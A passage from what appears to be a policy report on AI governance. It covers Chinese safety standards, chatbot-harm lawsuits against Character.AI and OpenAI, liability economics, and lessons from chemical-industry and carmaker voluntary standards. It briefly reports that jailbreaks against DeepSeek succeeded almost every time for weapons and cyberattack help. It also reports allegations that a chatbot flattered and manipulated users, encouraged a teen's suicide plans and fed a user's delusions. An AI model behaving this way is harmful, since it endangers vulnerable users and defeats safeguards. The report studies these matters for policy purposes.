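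Safeguards against more dangerous requests are much weaker. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried to get DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked without changes.

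DeepSeek's safeguards failed on the promotion of terrorism, which is on the official list of risks, as well as on subjects missing from it. The lack of compulsory jailbreak testing may therefore matter as much as the missing subjects. Jailbreaks also work on American models, though apparently less easily. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes an earlier evaluation by CAISI, a US government body, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The US government has an interest in such a finding, but Struppek and colleagues independently reached a similar view of DeepSeek's safeguards.

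### Guidance on weapons and loss of control

Chinese officials have known about these gaps for some time. TC260-003 told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. It gave no method for testing for any of this, and the 2024 draft of the national standard dropped the passage. The 31 risks in the final version include none of these abilities.

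In September 2025, TC260 returned to the subject in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern in the framework about misuse of open models and loss of control. It recommends regular testing for such risks. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called its emphasis on human control a "major leap". But the framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

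In July 2026, President Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, though DigiChina, in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, doubts that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by the term. TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework that September, and the government says it wants to speed up work on a national AI law. A draft standard in Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication as dangers, but its detailed tests cover only cyberattacks.

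Some Chinese researchers already track AI risks such as misuse and loss of control without a rule requiring it. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors these risks in models from 15 developers in China and abroad. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* explains that Concordia AI set it up partly because developers' own assessments lack common methods and independent checks. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. A future regulator could build on the platform, but it cannot make a company delay a release.

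### Whether open models escape the tests

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all release open models. The national standard covers companies that provide a service to the public through an app or a programming interface. Publishing weights is not clearly such a service, and the registry does not cover use outside China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that anyone can run an open model outside the developer's own products. A foreign company that does so gets none of the keyword filters or user monitoring that the standard requires.

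Some effects of the tests carry over to the weights. The standard applies its 90% pass mark to a model's answers before any filter changes them, so a developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers and can't rely on filtering them afterwards. This may help explain why CAISI found censorship in DeepSeek's models even when it ran the downloaded weights on its own computers. Users can still undo much of this training by training the model further.

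Beijing has so far tolerated the gap. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Open models have also helped spread Chinese technology around the world. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi encouraged open-source AI in the same July speech in which he warned about its dangers. In October, Concordia AI judged that China's new export controls on AI would not end open releases.

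The clearest case of a Chinese company going beyond the rules is Z.ai's handling of its open model GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company also published the model's hacking scores and worked with vetted security partners.

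Z.ai had no published framework that called for this delay, and no known Chinese rule did either. Z.ai may have been following OpenAI, which had slowed work on Astra over similar concerns a week earlier, or officials may have privately encouraged the delay. The delay was much milder than the restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before they can use the companies' most capable hacking models. Z.ai can't impose such a condition once people have downloaded the weights.

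## Lawsuits over chatbot harm

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. It never signed the White House or Seoul commitments, and neither required companies to test how a chatbot treats a vulnerable teenager. But it changed its product several times after families began to sue it in 2024. OpenAI, which had signed both, introduced parental controls five weeks after the first wrongful-death suit against it. (In a wrongful-death suit, a family claims that someone else's fault caused a relative's death.)

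The timing suggests that liability can change companies' behaviour where voluntary standards have not. However, news reports, regulators and new laws on companion chatbots also put pressure on companies to make similar changes, often within the same few weeks.

### Character.AI's changes after the first suits

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She claimed the company had been negligent and had sold a badly designed product without adequate warnings. Other families then accused the platform of giving their children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

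| Date | Lawsuits | Other pressure | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | National press coverage | Added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Texas attorney general opens an investigation | Announced a separate model for teenagers and planned parental controls |
| Spring 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | Senate Democrats ask about safety practices | Began sending activity reports to parents |
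| September and October 2025 | More families sue | Federal inquiry; California passes a law on companion chatbots | Blocked under-18s from open-ended chats |
| January 2026 | Company agrees to settle five cases, including Garcia's | California's law takes effect | |

The company probably introduced the pop-ups because of Garcia's suit, since it announced them at about the time she filed. Press coverage began then too, but reporters often quoted messages from her complaint and would have had less to publish without it.

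The ban on open-ended chats has more possible causes. Character.AI announced it on 29 October 2025, citing news reports and questions from regulators, not lawsuits. This explanation is weak evidence, because a company has good reason not to credit the people suing it. Sixteen days before the announcement, Governor Newsom had signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to remind known minors to take breaks. The law did not require a ban, so it can't fully explain one. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a federal bill that would have required the ban.

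The lawsuits also contributed to some of this other pressure. Garcia, who had become a public figure through her case, testified in the Senate and supported SB 243. Counting only the changes that no regulator or lawmaker had asked for would therefore understate the suits' effects.

State attorneys general later claimed that minors held 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. If that is right, the ban withdrew the company's main feature from about a tenth of its American accounts. SB 53 has not so far led any developer to give up as much. But nobody has shown how many teenagers got around the age limit, or whether fewer came to harm.

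The settlements also meant that no jury decided whether the company had been negligent or how much it owed. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case had refused, at that stage, to accept that the chatbot's output was protected speech, a defence that could have ended the case early. Other developers therefore learned that families could get past this defence at the start of a case, but not how much a company would have to pay if it lost.

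### OpenAI's response to the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged their son's plans and helped him write a note.

OpenAI published a statement that day, admitting that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and promising parental controls. It then said it would build a system to estimate users' ages, before releasing the parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the suit. In October it announced that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve how its models respond to people in distress.

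The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies on 11 September. California's law on companion chatbots followed in October. OpenAI had already promised parental controls by then, so neither prompted the promise, though both may have hurried the company. A letter from 44 attorneys general, who warned AI companies about children's safety the day before the Raines sued, could more plausibly have prompted it. But OpenAI's statement dealt with suicide and long conversations, which fits the lawsuit much better than a general warning.

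Meta's experience suggests that a developer may change its behaviour without a lawsuit. In August 2025, it restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers after Reuters published internal rules that had allowed romantic conversations with children. Bad publicity had very little effect on Mistral when it failed to publish a safety framework. Publicity seems to work better when it involves children in danger, which the public and politicians understand immediately.

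The new controls have gaps. In its complaint, the office of the Florida Attorney General (2026) objects that parents receive alerts only if a child's account is linked to theirs, which OpenAI does not require, and then only in "limited situations". It also objects that the free version of ChatGPT does not verify ages. Companies can easily add a feature after a suit, partly because American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence. Making the feature the default for every child is more expensive, though.

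On 6 November 2025, after the new controls were introduced, two legal organisations filed seven more suits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) lists wrongful death, assisted suicide, product liability and negligence among the claims. The plaintiffs say OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated users. In another case, Tech Justice Law represents Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. His complaint alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week.

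### How a standard enters a negligence case

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. A published safety standard mainly affects the second requirement. If most developers run a certain test, a plaintiff can argue that the test is practical and affordable and that a careful company would have run it too. A developer that never adopted the standard might lose a case because of it.

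A company that follows the standard has evidence of care, but not a complete defence. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Radio weather reports would have warned the captains to shelter, as some other captains did, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owners replied that tugs did not usually carry receivers, and only one company regularly supplied them.

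Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held the tug owners liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A good radio cost little compared with a barge and its cargo, so a careful owner would have bought one even if competitors did not.

Courts could apply the same reasoning to AI developers. Even the best safety frameworks scored poorly in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, so a developer could match its competitors and still fall well short of what a court considers reasonable. The plaintiff would have to identify a specific precaution that was available at a sensible cost and would probably have prevented the injury. This is easier for a crisis referral than for a test of whether a model might deceive its developer, because experts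 still disagree about how to run such a test.

A company's own policy can also be evidence that it knew about a danger and considered a precaution necessary. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, for example, discussed the risk that users would become emotionally reliant on the model, so OpenAI could hardly call that risk unforeseeable. But many American courts do not treat a breach of an internal policy as negligence in itself. Doing so would make companies that set themselves high standards easier to sue than companies that set none.

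The complaints about GPT-4o's one-week test are weak on causation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focused on severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Months of testing for those risks might not have revealed how the model would treat a suicidal teenager after hundreds of messages. The families have a better argument if they can show that OpenAI cut short other tests, or that more time would have led the company to look for this problem.

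Negligence is easier to prove when a company has broken a statutory standard. California courts presume that a company was negligent if it broke a safety law, the breach caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect that kind of victim from that kind of harm. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

SB 243 is directly relevant to suicides linked to chatbots, and it lets injured people sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 53 would help a bereaved family much less because it targets large-scale catastrophes. A developer that broke its published framework might owe the state a fine, but the violation might do little to help a family's lawsuit.

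Obeying a safety law, like following an industry standard, is usually evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more, unless the statute blocks such claims. A developer with a safety framework that requires little could therefore comply with SB 53 and still lose a negligence case. This is one way liability can make up for the law's lack of minimum standards.

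### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits after an accident with rules that apply beforehand. Both can lead firms to take precautions, and he identified four factors that determine which is likely to work better.

| Factor | Favours liability when | Favours regulation when |
|---|---|---|
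| Knowledge of the risk | The firm knows more than the state about the danger and how to reduce it | The state knows as much as the firm, or more |
| Ability to pay | The firm can pay for all the harm it might cause | The harm could exceed the firm's assets |
| Chance of a suit | Victims can identify who harmed them and prove it | Harm is widely spread, delayed or hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Few accidents happen, so courts have few cases to decide | Checking compliance is cheaper than deciding many cases |

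Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative cost generally favour liability, and that the other two factors favour regulation. Since most dangerous activities involve all four, he concluded that using both is often best. He also warned against making regulatory compliance a complete defence, because firms would then have no reason to do more than the rule required.

Liability suits harm to individual chatbot users fairly well, and has a much better chance of working there than with most of the dangers in safety frameworks. The developer has the test results and can change the model, and the conversation leaves a written record that a family can take to court. A company the size of OpenAI can afford to pay for many cases. Causation is still hard to prove when a person already had a serious illness or other troubles, and some families will not want to relive a death in public.

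If a terrorist used a model to help make a biological weapon, victims might never learn which model it was, or even that one was involved. The damage could also be far more than any developer could pay. Developers still know more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to make them disclose what they know but a poor reason to rely on lawsuits.

### A firm that cannot pay

A hypothetical developer has $75 million in assets, and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. Better testing would cost $5 million a year and cut that chance to 0.2%.

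The testing reduces expected harm by 0.8% of $1 billion, or $8 million, which is more than it costs. But the firm can lose no more than its $75 million, so testing saves the firm only 0.8% of that, or $600,000, and it does not test. Even if the firm were certain to be fined $1 million for not testing, the maximum per violation under SB 53, its benefit from testing would rise to only about $1.6 million.

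| Firm's assets | Chance that victims sue and win | Yearly benefit of testing to the firm | Does it pay $5 million to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 million | 100% | $0.6 million | No |
| $625 million | 100% | $5 million | Breaks even |
| $1 billion | 100% | $8 million | Yes |
| $1 billion | 50% | $4 million | No |

The last row shows that large assets are not enough if victims often can't prove their case. In the earlier formula for when compliance pays, limited assets and difficulty proving a case both reduce L, the damages a firm expects to avoid by complying.

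A legal duty to test would avoid the problem if a regulator could block the release of an untested model, because enforcement would not depend on whether the firm could pay for the harm afterwards. Compulsory insurance could also make testing worthwhile, since an insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion could charge about $8 million less once the firm tested. But the insurer would have to be able to judge the tests, and nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to price the risk with confidence.

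### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had once been worth $1 billion, but CNN reports it listed assets of $50 million to $100 million. It could have paid for some cases like Garcia's, but a few large verdicts would have exceeded everything it owned.

Lawsuits do not fully explain Character.AI's bankruptcy. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said legal costs had contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

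Bot Mutiny, citing Koebler's outlet 404 Media, reports that Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, which would not have covered the computing, let alone staff and lawyers. The ban on under-18s may have reduced its income, but the company had struggled to make a profit all along.

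In December, the company chose a buyer that bid more than $32 million for its platform. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of its technology and other intellectual property, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The two sums total about $52 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, so there may be little left for people whose claims are still undecided. Secured lenders are usually paid before them.

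Bankruptcy also weakens the deterrent for the platform's next owner. American bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take over a business without its old liabilities. The new owner would still be liable for harm it caused itself, but could acquire the models and users without paying for the deaths that led to the suits. Families may therefore look for a richer defendant. Garcia also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, and Google joined the settlement.

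### Florida and Hawaii turn promises into claims

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The state's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, calls it the first suit by a state against the company. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida wants civil penalties and a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent.

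Florida relies heavily on OpenAI's statements about safety. Its complaint quotes the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and cites advertising in which it told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. The complaint contrasts these assurances with the deaths of users and with the testing of GPT-4o. It alleges that OpenAI moved the model's launch forward to beat Google by a day and allowed one week for tests that needed months. It also alleges that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida argues that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a more extensive evaluation.

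Florida also cites a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on controlling future AI systems. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The complaint alleges that the team received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, mostly on the oldest and worst chips. Those percentages may be consistent with the promise, because if OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, 2% of the new total would equal 20% of the old one. A court could settle whether the promise was kept by ordering OpenAI to produce its records, which outsiders who monitor voluntary commitments cannot do.

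OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT was safe are more useful to the state than its promise of computing power for a research team. A parent might let a child use ChatGPT because an advertisement called it safe, so a false assurance could mislead a customer. Very few parents would have known how much computing power the team got, so the broken promise is better evidence of the company's priorities than of deception that harmed a particular Floridian.

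The Hawaii case was a private suit against OpenAI, filed in federal court in May 2025 by Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who had tried to get AI safety laws passed there. He wanted a judge to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until it introduced better safeguards. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, he wrote that he was asking the company to follow standards it had "publicly endorsed". These included the 20% promise and the principles in its essay on planning for artificial general intelligence.

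OpenAI replied that Hunt had suffered no injury and was asking the court to settle questions of policy, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The judge dismissed the case that September because Hunt lacked standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a personal stake in the outcome. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that Hunt described only possible future harms, which would affect him no differently from other residents. The court also noted that other companies with similar systems could continue to operate in Hawaii, so stopping OpenAI might not remove the danger. The judge allowed Hunt to try again, and in October OpenAI was still arguing that he had no case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

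Hunt's case shows why private lawsuits are a poor way to enforce promises about catastrophic risk. A member of the public usually can't sue over a broken promise before it has hurt them, and after a catastrophe it is too late. A state's consumer protection law may let it act against deception without waiting for an injured person to sue. But the attorney general still has to decide to bring a case, and the one Florida's attorney general brought is about children and violence as well as broken promises.

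### Whether companies will promise less

Lawsuits can make a company's promises more binding than it intended. OpenAI's safety commitments to the White House had no enforcement procedure, but a state can now cite similar statements in court. Lines's complaint includes a claim of negligent undertaking. Under this doctrine, a company that takes on the job of protecting someone must do it with reasonable care, at least if its carelessness increases the danger or the person relies on its protection. A company whose chatbot offers crisis help, for instance, could have a duty to provide that help competently.

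As with SB 53, the obvious way for a company to reduce its legal risk is to promise less or use vaguer wording. In a small example from Florida's complaint, OpenAI changed its description of ChatGPT's memory feature from making it "more helpful as you chat" to making responses more relevant and personalised. The new wording is a little easier to defend, but OpenAI may only have wanted to be clearer.

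Vague wording gives a company less protection when its product injures someone. A claim about defective design does not depend on a promise, and a company that says nothing about a known danger may face a claim for failing to warn. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tug owners were held liable for not carrying working radios, though they had never promised to carry them. Developers also need to reassure parents, schools and businesses, so they can't remove every statement about safety from their advertising.

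Developers probably have the strongest incentive to promise less about testing and catastrophic risk. Few customers choose a chatbot because of its developer's threshold for biological weapons, and a company that sets no threshold is unlikely to be sued by someone injured as a result. Lawsuits could therefore lead developers to improve how their chatbots respond to teenagers in crisis but also to make their safety frameworks vaguer.

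## Chemical plants and car brakes: voluntary standards under public scrutiny

A vague promise is hard to enforce, whether in court or through public pressure on a company's reputation. After the Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies promised to keep reducing pollution and accidents but did not say by how much. Researchers have found no sign that this promise cut pollution, although it may have made the companies' plants safer. By contrast, twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic brakes to nearly all their new cars by a fixed date, and all twenty met their target.

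### Responsible Care

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of the whole industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People did not distinguish between companies unless they lived near a plant.

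Investors also began to treat the companies as a group. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) measured how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other chemical companies. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value within five days. In the five years after Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1%. Every company therefore had a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety.

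The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with the Responsible Care program. All members had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

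Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, 130 of which belonged to the programme in 1990.

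The researchers gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that level. This prevented large plants from looking badly run just because they were large.

Members were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The gap was small, about a ninth of the normal year-to-year variation in firms' scores. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within the same firm, partly because few firms joined or left. The study is therefore better evidence that membership did not help than that it did harm.

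Pollution fell by nearly half across the industry over the same decade, so the association could truthfully have said that its members were getting cleaner. But after 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the companies outside it.

The main weakness of the study is that companies chose whether to join. In an early version of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that companies may have joined because they were already struggling to cut pollution and wanted help. If so, their slow progress would not be the programme's fault.

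To deal with this, the two researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The researchers can then compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants whose owners did not join. This works only if cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, which may not be true when a company's plants share engineers.

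Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. The average plant in the sample cut its pollution by 4% a year, so the estimated increase equals about four years of average cuts.

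### How a weak firm gains from a shared good name

Joining an environmental programme might make a company pollute more, and an invented example shows why. Ten equal firms share a reputation. When one firm cleans up, it spends $4 million, and the improvement in the industry's reputation is worth $1 million to each of the ten.

If all ten firms clean up, each gains $10 million and pays $4 million, which leaves $6 million. A firm that joins the programme but doesn't clean up still gains $9 million from the other nine and pays nothing, so it is $3 million better off. Every firm has the same reason not to clean up, and if none do, nobody gains anything. A penalty of more than $3 million would remove that reason. A firm large enough to receive half of the $10 million benefit from its own clean-up would not need a penalty, because it would gain $5 million and pay $4 million. King and Lenox give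 DuPont as an example of a company with so much at stake that it would join regardless of what others did.

Membership can also protect a weak firm from scrutiny. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all have signed the same code. After an accident, a member can argue that it followed accepted practice and so was not negligent. With less outside pressure, the company may put less effort into controlling its pollution.

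The chemical industry's shared reputation did recover. Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, an average accident had almost no effect on other companies' share prices. The improvement came from accidents at member firms, which no longer alarmed investors about the rest of the industry. But members' shares were no better protected from other companies' accidents than non-members' shares were, so a company could benefit without joining.

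Barnett and King think better communication may explain the recovery. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and members helped one another respond quickly to accidents. If so, the industry repaired its reputation without cutting pollution faster. Companies that fear losing reputation and sales have less reason to comply if public relations can prevent the loss and costs less than compliance.

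The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a summary of another study of Responsible Care, concludes that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on forcing the minority of free-riders to comply.

### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two researchers found a much more favourable result on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about 3 a year for every 100 plants. They counted only accidents that killed someone or hospitalised at least three people.

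The exact figure of 69% is doubtful. The researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members had more accidents than non-members, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The 69% reduction is measured against the 4.31 accidents that the model predicts members would have had outside the programme, almost four times the rate at non-members. The result was also significant only at the 10% level, not the customary 5%.

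A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants, which implies they would have had 2.25 without membership, so the reduction was about 30%. Membership probably prevented some accidents, but the evidence doesn't establish how many.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to what each costs a company. Accidents lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some of them fairly cheaply by focusing more on safety. Responsible Care encouraged that focus, since chief executives had to sign the annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Scholz explains the effect of workplace inspections the same way.

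Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the database, so a company might spend a lot and gain little. On this account, the voluntary programme worked where managers had neglected safety measures that already paid for themselves, but it did not make companies take expensive measures that mainly benefited their neighbours.

### Outside certification

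The association eventually accepted that self-assessment was not enough. In 2002 the association told *Duke Chronicle*, which had asked about the research, that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 it required members to have the whole management system independently certified, with first audits to be completed by the end of 2007.

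Third-party certification does not seem to have reduced emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

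One likely reason is that a company had to show auditors it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, an early draft of the emissions study). An honest, independent auditor could therefore certify a plant that polluted heavily.

According to the same draft, government rules also came to cover more of the original Responsible Care activities, rising from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002. By the time certification began, the law required members and non-members to do many of the same things, so a voluntary programme had less left to change.

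King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The threat of a shutdown may explain the institute's better record, but nuclear operators also faced less competition than chemical companies, which could be another reason.

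### Twenty carmakers and one target

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. In March 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, announced that twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the American market had promised to make the technology standard. IIHS and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had negotiated the promise.

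Each company had to fit the brakes to at least 95% of its cars and light trucks in the production year ending on 31 August 2023. The deadline for heavier vehicles was 2025 or later. The companies reported their figures every year, and IIHS published each company's figures under its name. The table shows the percentage of light vehicles that eight of the slower companies fitted with the brakes.

| Company | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
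|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| General Motors | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Maserati | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Mitsubishi | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Kia | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Ford | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
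| **Companies that had met the target (of 20)** | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |

Tesla and Mercedes-Benz were the first to meet the automatic emergency braking target, and Audi and Volvo followed a year later, according to IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019). Ford improved fastest of the large companies. Fiat Chrysler made little progress for three years, and IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) quotes the magazine publisher Consumer Reports demanding that it "especially" explain how it would catch up. Fiat Chrysler caught up two years later, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022).

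By 2020 Jaguar Land Rover was about to make automatic brakes standard on all its models. It has zeros partly because it had not confirmed that the brakes met the performance test in the promise.

General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati and Porsche were the last to meet the target, all in the final year allowed (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023).

### How much time the promise saved

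When the carmakers made their promise, NHTSA (2016) estimated that it would make automatic emergency braking standard three years sooner than a formal rule could. IIHS estimated that having the technology three years earlier would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. IIHS based its later forecasts of the promise's effects on research showing that cars with both collision warnings and automatic braking have half as many rear-end crashes as cars with neither.

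The three years are a forecast, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the promise. The federal rule that followed gives carmakers until September 2029, six years after the last of them met the voluntary target. But the rule is harder to meet than that target, and the regulator might have acted sooner if the industry had promised nothing. Some companies would have fitted the brakes anyway, because Tesla, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz already had them on more than 90% of their cars in 2018.

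The promise also set a low standard. A car passed if it slowed by at least 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by at least 5 in both. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said this would save few lives, if any, according to the Associated Press' *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016). Many carmakers did more than the promise required, such as adding systems that detect pedestrians.

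### The federal rule of 2024

In May 2024, NHTSA issued a binding standard for automatic emergency brakes. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires them on all new light vehicles, whereas the voluntary promise allowed companies to leave them off 5% of vehicles. The brakes must also work for pedestrians, whom the promise did not mention.

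The regulator had proposed much stricter requirements a year earlier. Cars would have had to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 50 miles per hour and stop for pedestrians at up to 40, including in the dark. IIHS had asked for the night-time requirement because fatal pedestrian crashes are most common at night and most systems did not work well then.

Carmakers asked for changes, and NHTSA agreed to some minor ones in November 2024. In January 2025, it delayed the effective date of those changes. Harris, Cheatum and Brown reported in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that a lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when or in what form the rule would take effect.

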